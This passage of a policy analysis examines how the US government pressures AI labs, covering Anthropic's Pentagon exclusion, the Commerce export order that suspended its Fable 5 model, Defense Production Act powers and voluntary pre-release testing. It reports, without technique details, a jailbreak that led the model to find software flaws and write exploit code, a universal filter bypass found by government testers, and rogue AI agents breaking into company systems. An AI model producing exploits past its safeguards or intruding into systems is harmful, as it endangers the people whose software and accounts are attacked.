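Civilian agencies can't cut off Anthropic just because the president told them to on February 27. They can still choose another model, and any agency head could try to exclude Anthropic under section 4713, as the Pentagon did. Each agency would have to make its own findings, but the D.C. Circuit has shown that it will accept fairly thin ones.

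In the bargaining test, Lin's ruling reduces L, the loss a lab has to fear. The largest potential loss came from the threat that thousands of contractors would have to give up Anthropic in all their business, and the government no longer defends that threat. But the D.C. Circuit's ruling probably raises p, the chance that officials will carry out a threat, because they now know that they can exclude a lab for openly refusing a contract term and win in court. The lower L likely matters more to Anthropic, which gets only a small share of its business from the federal government, while a company that depended on defense work would worry more about the higher p.

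The majority's reasoning could also apply to how a lab trains its models, not just to permitted uses. If training a model to refuse requests counts as manipulation, the Pentagon could threaten to designate a lab over that training. No court has considered such a case.

### The appeals

On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which requires a majority of them to agree. The company argued that the ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Former national security officials, including former CIA director Leon Panetta, and a group of Catholic theologians filed in support, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

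The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. This is a small sample, and it doesn't show how often the court denied such petitions. If the court denies this one, Anthropic can still ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. The exclusion stays in force until a court rules otherwise.

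The government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, on April 2. Both sides then asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit. A permanent injunction normally replaces a preliminary one, so the government would need a new appeal to overturn the August ruling. The contractor ban would be awkward to defend because the government has already conceded that no statute allowed it.

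## Export controls and compulsory powers over released models

After the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, the company could still sell Claude to almost everyone else. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered it to deny foreigners access to its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. The order relied on export law, which applies to a lab even if it has never sold anything to the government. The Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon had threatened to use against Anthropic in February, also applies whether or not a company has government contracts.

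### How an export rule cuts off Americans

An export control requires a company to get a license before it sends certain things abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the main rules for commercial products, the Export Administration Regulations, which cover technical know-how as well as goods. The rules also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. An engineer on a work visa counts as a foreigner, but citizens and permanent residents don't.

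Suppose a French engineer on a work visa and an American use the same model in the same San Francisco office. If using the model counts as receiving its technology, the lab would need a license to serve the French engineer but not the American, so it would have to know each user's nationality before the model responds.

Cloud services aren't built to check users' nationality. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that people sign up with an email address, aren't asked for their nationality, and can easily disguise their location. Business customers are harder to screen because their software may send requests on behalf of hundreds of employees. Anthropic had no time to prepare because the order took effect immediately. Given months, a lab could perhaps demand proof of citizenship, though many customers would presumably go elsewhere.

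### The authority Commerce used

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the order as an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that it now needs a license for something. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China, according to Just Security. The letters take effect without public notice or comment and usually stay private, but Bloomberg published this one on June 16.

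Lutnick cited two authorities, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines. The regulation 15 C.F.R. § 744.22 lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The statute 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1) allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

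Lutnick wrote in the letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, Dawn reported, but he gave no evidence and didn't explain how. He required a license for exports "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement therefore covers users such as a hospital in Canada as well as a Russian spy agency.

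In a letter, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process in section 4817 (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, later testified that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter doesn't need one (S&P Global, 2026). That leaves the public-notice question open. Export law also exempts these decisions from the statute companies normally use to challenge federal agencies, so a lab that thinks an order is baseless has few ways to fight it.

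The law probably does not cover ordinary use of a model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things that Commerce might be trying to control.

| Target of the control | Who would lose access | How well export law fits |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, the numbers that make it up | Mainly foreign staff who handle them | Well, because the weights are the technology itself |
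| Dangerous answers, such as working attack code | Foreign users who would receive them | Arguably, if an answer is information needed to develop or use a controlled item |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Poorly, because someone who sends prompts never receives the weights |

Lutnick chose the broadest of these. But BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely isn't an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that the law didn't already cover it.

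Commerce could answer that a model differs from other software because a rival can send it a huge number of questions and train a copy on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese labs do this. Harvard Law Review argues that people can also reverse-engineer ordinary programs, with effort, yet the deemed-export rule still excludes programs in the form that computers run. This seems the better reading of the rule, though no court has settled it.

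Anthropic complied without suing. On June 23, one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the judge with little to decide.

### From the release to the shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday, June 9. Fable, the public version, has strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos has fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive security program. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the Fable release several times and heard no objection.

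On the night of Thursday, June 11, Amazon called administration officials. Its researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards, and had used it to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning.

Amazon invests in Anthropic and resells its models, so the call could cost it money. Amazon wouldn't discuss the details, but said that governments often ask large cloud providers for advice on security risks. It may have worried about its own government customers, or thought the finding was serious.

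On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Anthropic didn't comply. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's older models stayed online.

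In calls that day, Dario Amodei argued that the jailbreak was narrow, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the government's version, saying that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model and that the company had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". The two sides disagree about how much officials explained, but agree that Anthropic refused a request and then obeyed an order.

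### The talks and the return of the models

On June 15, senior technical staff from Anthropic went to the Commerce Department to negotiate. The talks continued daily, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

On June 26, Lutnick let a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, and restored access for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable stayed blocked. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable, but the government had a list of who would be using it, while anyone could sign up for Fable.

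Lutnick lifted all the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a fragile truce.

### Was the jailbreak dangerous enough?

Anthropic's own description of Mythos 5 helps the government's case. The company says the model finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable is the same model behind filters, so a hole in the filters might expose all of that ability. Officials couldn't easily tell within a day how far Amazon's technique would extend. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* describes the cautious approach as stopping the export first and settling the technical merits later.

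Semafor reported, in a story cited by Fortune, that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Semafor couldn't say what evidence supported the suspicion. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House never raised Chinese access to Mythos in its conversations with the company.

Critics answered that the jailbreak hadn't revealed anything special. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company tested eight other models and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. They included OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If a Chinese model can do the same work, Chinese military intelligence doesn't lose much by being denied Fable.

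Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it, also thought the government had overreacted. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask, and that models need to answer them if defenders are to keep up with attackers. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the government's testing center, later agreed that both the original and the revised safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

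The comparison with other models is good evidence that Amazon's specific finding was minor. It doesn't rule out that someone could have turned the technique into something worse, which officials had to worry about on June 12. But every lab's models have some jailbreaks, so the same worry could justify suspending almost any powerful model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) makes this point and warns that such a standard would essentially halt new releases across the industry. An administration official answered that no other model had reached the level of Mythos.

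Officials gave a second reason that had little to do with Amazon's finding. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), one official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within a few weeks. This is a more sensible reason to delay a model that is unusually good at hacking, but it was also a reason to object before the release, when Anthropic says it gave the government the chance to do so.

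The government could easily have defended a short pause to check Amazon's report, but its order is harder to justify because it covered every ally and Anthropic's own foreign engineers, some of whom may have been needed to fix the problem.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity, according to a copy of Lutnick's June 30 letter seen by Reuters (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

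These terms are vague. An earlier letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), said Anthropic would work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". It did not explain "releases", which could mean anything from telling officials the launch date to letting them choose it.

Anthropic published its own, more detailed list. It promised government partners earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint security research, and help with a voluntary standard for the whole industry. Anthropic said the list combined existing work with new proposals, so some of it is weak evidence of government leverage, especially since Amodei had argued days before the order that the government should be able to block dangerous models.

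The change to Fable is better evidence. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks it more than 99 percent of the time, but it also stops more harmless coding and debugging requests. Anthropic maintained throughout that the behavior was routine defensive work. It had refused when officials asked it to withdraw the model, but once the model was offline, it made the product somewhat worse for paying customers to fix a problem it considered minor. It might have blocked the technique anyway, but probably less urgently and with fewer false alarms.

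In the bargaining test, the order changed L, the loss from refusing. Before June 12, Anthropic was refusing a request without knowing the penalty. Afterward, every day without an agreement kept its best model off the market, while C, the burden of agreeing, was a stricter filter and some promises about cooperation. A company in that position would probably settle even if it thought it could win in court.

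The shutdown also had drawbacks for the government. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and said it showed why Europe needs its own AI. If foreign customers conclude that an American model can suddenly become unavailable, all the American labs may lose sales. Officials would probably hesitate more over a six-month shutdown than an 18-day one.

### The effect on later releases

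OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26, the same day Commerce partly reopened access to Mythos. At the government's request, OpenAI offered the model first to a small group of partners and delayed the public launch. Semafor described the partners as government-approved, while OpenAI said only that it had told the government they were participating.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal." His comment suggests OpenAI would have released the model more widely if officials hadn't asked it to wait.

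It is less clear that OpenAI agreed because of the Anthropic order. President Trump's order on voluntary previews, signed on June 2, also provided for early access by trusted partners. OpenAI might have followed that order anyway, and it described the limited launch as a short-term step toward wider availability. But Commerce had shut down a rival's model two weeks before OpenAI was asked to delay its own, so OpenAI would surely have considered what might happen if it refused. One person told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime" and that companies would not cross the White House again.

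Kessler came close to confirming this in July. S&P Global reported that, when asked how the government could get the next lab to cooperate, Kessler said it had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread. Kessler added that labs tempted to skip the executive order's process now knew this. The process is formally voluntary, and the administration had deliberately avoided creating a licensing system. Yet when Fable returned, Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

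The order clearly changed Fable, and it probably helped officials get OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. Its effect on the timing of Anthropic's later releases is less clear, because Anthropic had already been giving the government early access to models.

### The Defense Production Act

An export control stops a company from supplying a model, whereas the Defense Production Act can make a company supply one. Congress passed the act during the Korean War so that the president could put defense orders ahead of a company's other work. The president can impose these orders on any company he finds "capable of their performance", including one that has never sold to the government. Willfully violating the act is a crime.

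Presidents have used the act for many purposes. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, from the Congressional Research Service, lists the COVID-19 pandemic, the war in Ukraine, clean energy and mineral production among the recent ones. In October 2023 President Biden invoked the act to make developers of the most powerful AI models report their safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

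But the act has limits. The original version also let the government requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Officials therefore can't simply use the act to seize a model's weights. Most of the remaining powers are also temporary. They lapsed for a time in the autumn of 2025 and were due to expire on September 30, 2026. A bill before Congress in August would have extended them for five years.

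In February, Secretary Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic as an alternative to designating it a supply-chain risk. Using the act would have meant declaring the company essential to national security, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California later noted contradicts treating it as a threat to national security. The two threats make more sense as a bargaining tactic, since the designation would punish Anthropic for refusing and the act would let the government override its refusal.

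### Can the act remove usage limits?

The day after the meeting, Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the answer depends on exactly what the government demands. The Pentagon could have asked for the same Claude on different contract terms, or for a different version of Claude.

The first demand is easier to defend because Anthropic's limits were only contract terms, so delivering the same model without them wouldn't require the company to build anything. Anthropic could point to Commerce's regulations, which normally let a company reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale. A usage policy looks like such a term. The government could reply that "terms of sale" means price and delivery. In any case, Commerce can direct a company to accept an order it could otherwise reject.

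But training also affects what Claude will do. If the model refused to help select targets, the Pentagon might demand a retrained version. The regulations also let a company reject orders for items it doesn't supply, and Anthropic could say it has never made a Claude without these refusals. The government's best answer would be that Anthropic already makes Claude Gov, so the new version would be another adjustment to an existing product. A court might see a large difference between adjusting a product and making engineers remove a safeguard they consider essential. Anthropic could also argue that the government was forcing it to express values it rejects, a free speech claim that courts haven't resolved for AI models.

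Even if the government won in court, it might not get what it wanted. It can order a company to deliver a model, but it would struggle to check whether reluctant researchers had done their best work, and some of them might quit. The threat of such an order is most useful for getting a company to drop a contract term, because a lawyer can do that quickly.

Hegseth never carried out this threat against Anthropic. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim had objected at once, saying Congress didn't pass the act to give officials "tools to extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Representative Sam Liccardo planned an amendment to the act in response, according to Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026). Congress must renew the act regularly, so using it in a way that angers members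 could put the whole law at risk.

### A lab that refuses all government business

A lab can escape the pressure of contracts and clearances by giving them up, but it would still be subject to export controls and the Defense Production Act. Commerce didn't cite any Anthropic contract in the June order, and a lab with no federal customers would have had to obey it too. An order under the Defense Production Act would override a lab's refusal to sell to the government.

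Commercial success makes a company less vulnerable to losing a Pentagon contract but more vulnerable to export controls, because a company with hundreds of millions of users has more to lose when an order takes its best model offline.

A lab could reduce its exposure by publishing its weights. Export rules generally exempt software that is already widely available, and nobody can recall downloaded copies. But the lab would also lose control over who uses the model and for what, which Anthropic was trying to keep.

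## Government testing before a model is released

Labs show the government their models before release under voluntary agreements with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center. Since August 2026, a separate framework has covered models that are unusually good at hacking. No federal law requires labs to submit models before release, and neither arrangement lets the testers block one. But a lab that declines testing has to consider what other officials might do, especially after the June export order.

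### The agreements with CAISI

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements in August 2024. They promised to give the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and renegotiated both agreements to fit its own priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements in May 2026.

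Labs often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The public version may refuse a question about making a pathogen, and a refusal doesn't show testers whether the model could have answered. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing on classified systems, where testers could presumably compare a model's answers with secrets that most of the lab's researchers aren't allowed to see.

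By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that the labs still hadn't released. Labs usually have unreleased models in development, so this isn't evidence that bad results held any back. NIST describes the aim as "voluntary product improvements". Its announcement mentions no minimum testing period, pass mark or power to delay a launch, so the lab decides what to do with the results.

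CAISI is also poorly placed to pressure AI companies. ABC News reported that the administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and that his successor resigned after a few months.

### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump's June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the security agencies a larger role. Under the order, agencies develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days.

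| | CAISI agreements | Executive order |
|---|---|---|
| Main agencies | CAISI, with experts from other agencies | National Security Agency, Treasury and the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA |
| What they look for | National security capabilities and risks in general | Advanced hacking ability |
| Timing | Before and after release, with no published deadline | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model |
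| Secrecy | Some classified testing | Classified benchmark |
| Who decides on release | The lab | The lab |

The 30 days come before the model goes to trusted partners, who may get it well before the public launch. A lab that wanted its partners to have a model on October 1 would give the government access from about September 1, and everyone else would get the model later.

The labs seem to have had some influence on these terms. A draft that Trump rejected in May allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

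The order rules out using its testing section to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This gives labs limited protection, because another section preserves every power agencies already have by law. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce used export law to restrict Anthropic's models. The order also gives companies no rights they can enforce in court, so a lab that had completed the full 30 days couldn't cite that to stop a later restriction.

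Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House finalized the testing framework in early August, a few weeks after rogue AI agents had broken into companies' systems. The framework's text remained unpublished, so outsiders couldn't check what the labs were volunteering for.

### What the tests have changed

In the clearest case, from 2025, CAISI found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and acts for its user. A skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI reported fixing them within one business day. CAISI had seen the product before launch but found the holes afterward, so its early access didn't delay the release.

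Anthropic made a larger change after CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested the filters meant to keep Claude from helping with dangerous weapons. The testers found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the filters on a wide range of questions, and Anthropic said this led it to restructure its safeguards. Because the two governments worked together, it is hard to say how much of the change was due to CAISI.

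In both cases the testers found problems that the company had its own reasons to fix. No lab wants strangers to hijack its customers' accounts, and Anthropic had built the filters to stop the kind of misuse that the jailbreak allowed. The tests led to changes in the products, but they are weak evidence that the government has leverage over the companies.

OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 is better evidence of government leverage, since the company seems to have wanted a wider release. But OpenAI limited the launch at officials' request and didn't attribute the delay to a bad test result.

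### Choosing the first users

The June order also invites labs to choose their early partners together with the government. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* describes this as giving the government a say in which firms get early access. The choice matters because a bank or power company that gets early access to a model that is good at hacking can find and fix its weaknesses before attackers have a similar one.

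Anthropic had started limiting access on its own in April 2026, when it offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners in Project Glasswing because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said it had discussed the model with US officials, but it isn't clear whether they influenced the choice of partners. In late June, Commerce Secretary Lutnick decided which companies could regain access to the next version, Mythos 5. He did this under the export order, not through voluntary testing.

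The US government has also influenced which outside testers see a model. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the UK's AI Security Institute wouldn't get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. According to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), the *Telegraph* then reported that the Trump administration had asked developers not to share new models with the institute before release, and had now dropped the request.

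This is some of the best evidence that officials can change how labs test their models. The British institute had been testing both companies' models since 2024, and the request is the best publicly known explanation for the break. But the labs gave up little by complying. They lost a useful outside check for a few weeks and could keep working with CAISI, so we can't tell from this episode whether they would have given up something they cared about more.

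### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4, has no publicly known power to approve or stop a model's release. Trump's post, quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), gave it the task of "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" to keep the country ahead in AI. Jay Clayton's deputies on the Force are Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Under Secretary of War Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The Force reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026).

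These officials have considerable power in their other jobs. Ferguson's agency can investigate companies, and Michael wrote the Pentagon's case for designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A lab would be unwise to treat their requests as mere advice. When the Force started work in mid-October, it told labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

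The Force has also been following up on a safety accord from late September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a four-point plan that relies on internal controls and independent audits, as Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported. The plan had no dates. In early December, after a meeting with the Force, the companies agreed to some:

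| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

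Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Dates do make it easier to see who has broken a promise. But each lab hires its own auditor, so the accord gives the government less direct knowledge of the models than CAISI's testing does. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, isn't among the six signatories. A large developer can apparently stay out of the accord, though Microsoft may not have been pressured to sign.

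The White House has meanwhile become more involved with CAISI. Around April, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the center, Reuters reported, and a White House official later blamed the plan to move three senior staff on coordination problems with Commerce. Some critics worry that the White House could now soften CAISI's findings to please the industry, while others think the center might gain prominence and perhaps money, according to ABC News. The move could also make the labs more cautious, because the people who see their test results would work more closely with the people who set AI policy.

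### Is voluntary testing an informal license?

On paper, testing falls short of a real licensing system, because a lab does not have to submit its model and a bad result cannot stop the release. But Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* argues that taking part may be close to mandatory in practice, because a lab that refuses risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Jeffrey Kessler's July remark about the "tools" available against uncooperative labs supports this view. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggests that developers consider building the 30 days into their release schedules.

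The longer testing delays a launch, the stronger such a threat must be to make a lab wait. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in about $5.6 billion a month. Suppose a new model would add 5 percent to that, or $280 million. A full 30-day delay would cost the company $280 million, while an 18-day shutdown like June's would cost $168 million. On these numbers, the threat of a similar shutdown wouldn't justify waiting, even if the lab was certain it would happen.

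A lab can do much of its own testing while the government has the model, so government testing may delay release by only a few days. If the delay is five days, taking part costs the lab about $47 million. Taking part is then worthwhile if the lab thinks refusing carries a more than 28 percent chance of a shutdown. A shutdown would probably also drive away some customers who had already built products on the model, which would lower that threshold.

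The June episode suggests that taking part doesn't remove the danger, as this calculation assumes it does. Commerce restricted Fable 5 three days after its release, even though Anthropic had reportedly told officials about it in advance. In this respect, the voluntary system is worse for the labs than a formal license, which would at least have given Anthropic a permission to point to and would probably have come with a procedure for revoking it.

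A bad test result can't block a release by itself, but it could give Commerce evidence for an export order. A lab that hands over a model without its safeguards therefore trusts officials not to misread what they find. So far there is no documented case of CAISI's results being used against a lab. Amazon's researchers raised the alarm over Fable, and CAISI's staff later praised the model's safeguards.

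Secrecy makes the system harder to judge. In late 2024 the AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart published joint reports on new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By August 2026 Congress was asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports, ABC News reported. Some results have to stay secret, since details of how a model helps with weapons would be dangerous to release. But if the government never publishes even a summary, outsiders can't tell whether a lab ignored a serious warning or officials exaggerated a minor one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a critique of the June order, objects to relying on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

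The labs also have good reasons to want government testing. The most dangerous facts about nuclear weapons are classified, so a lab can't easily check whether its model has inferred them. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, to build a filter that separates worrying questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic could hardly have done this as well alone, and a private auditor wouldn't have helped much.

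Some labs even want more demanding tests. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that by September 2026, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organization that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join that organization, so an AI body that closely copied it would make testing compulsory. Companies that took part in testing only out of fear would be unlikely to propose this, though the labs may also prefer a body they helped design to one run by the National Security Agency.

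## Regulatory goodwill as an unspoken bargain

Regulatory goodwill is the favorable use of official discretion over rules, licenses, permits and investigations. Some critics suspect that the Trump administration trades it, helping companies that praise the president, pledge investments and give money, and making trouble for those that don't. In 2025 officials openly gave a chipmaker an export license in exchange for a share of revenue. The evidence of similar trades with AI labs rests mostly on the timing of events. Friendly relations with the administration also haven't reliably protected the labs. In 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) subpoenaed both Anthropic and OpenAI, even though OpenAI's president had given $25 million to Trump's main political fund.

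### What officials can offer

The labs especially wanted help against state AI laws, because a company that offers one model nationwide may have to build it to satisfy the strictest state. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on most state AI regulation, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. On December 11 President Trump acted without Congress, issuing the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025).

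In his *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Trump told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also ordered a review to find laws that force models to alter truthful answers, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept such laws, according to AGORA, a database of AI policy.

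The order did less for the labs than it might seem. A president can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges to strike down state laws. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2025), in *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards*, expected legal hurdles. Trump also asked for a draft federal law to override the states, but the law firm Moore & Van Allen notes that the draft was to leave them free to protect children, regulate data centers and set rules for their own use of AI. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported that a new federal proposal in July 2026 singled out a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination that the state had already repealed.

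States can still use their general consumer laws. On October 14, 2026, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI for marketing ChatGPT as safe, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*.

Action against state laws is also a poor reward for loyalty, because it helps every lab. Anthropic opposed the ten-year ban, but if the ban had passed, it would still have freed Anthropic and every other lab from state rules. Officials have more leverage when they can help one company without helping its competitors.

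| Favor | Example | Can officials deny it to one company? |
|---|---|---|
| Action against state AI laws | Executive order of December 2025 | No |
| Permits and land for data centers | July 2025 order to speed up permits, and Energy Department plans for data centers at four federal sites | Yes, site by site |
| Chip export licenses | November 2025 approval of chip sales to G42 and Humain, Gulf partners of OpenAI and xAI | Yes |
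| Diplomatic help | Trump's September 2025 threat of trade action after the European Union fined Google | Yes |
| Restraint in enforcement | July 2025 plan to review FTC investigations begun under President Biden | Yes |

As with clearances, officials can hurt a company through delay alone. OpenAI's planned data center in the United Arab Emirates needs American chips, which require export licenses. A few months of unexplained delay in granting those licenses could cost the project a lot of money.

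### What the labs have given

On January 21, 2025, the day after his inauguration, Trump announced Stargate at the White House. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of SoftBank, and Larry Ellison of Oracle stood beside him. Their companies planned to spend up to $500 billion on American AI infrastructure over four years. Trump promised to use emergency declarations to help them get electricity.

Trump got a huge investment to announce and the companies got a promise of help, which looks like an exchange, but OpenAI gave up very little by letting him take some of the credit. Construction at Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas, had begun in 2024, before the election, and OpenAI needed the computing capacity so badly that it would surely have built much of it under any president.

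Anthropic also made this kind of pledge in November 2025, when it announced plans for $50 billion of data centers, starting in Texas and New York, and said they would advance the goals of the administration's AI Action Plan. Three months later the president ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

Political donations are easier to count, because campaign law requires disclosure of many of them. The main ones by frontier labs and their leaders were:

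| Donor | Amount | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (xAI) | More than $250 million | Groups supporting Trump and other Republicans in 2024 |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), personally | $1 million | Trump's 2025 inauguration |
| Google | $1 million | Trump's 2025 inauguration |
| Greg Brockman (OpenAI's president) and his wife Anna | $25 million | MAGA Inc., Trump's main super PAC, in September 2025 |
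| Anthropic | $20 million | Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards, in February 2026 |

Brockman also helped fund Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict state AI laws and started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate its spending with a candidate. Anthropic funded the other side of the debate over strict state AI laws while it was negotiating with the Pentagon.

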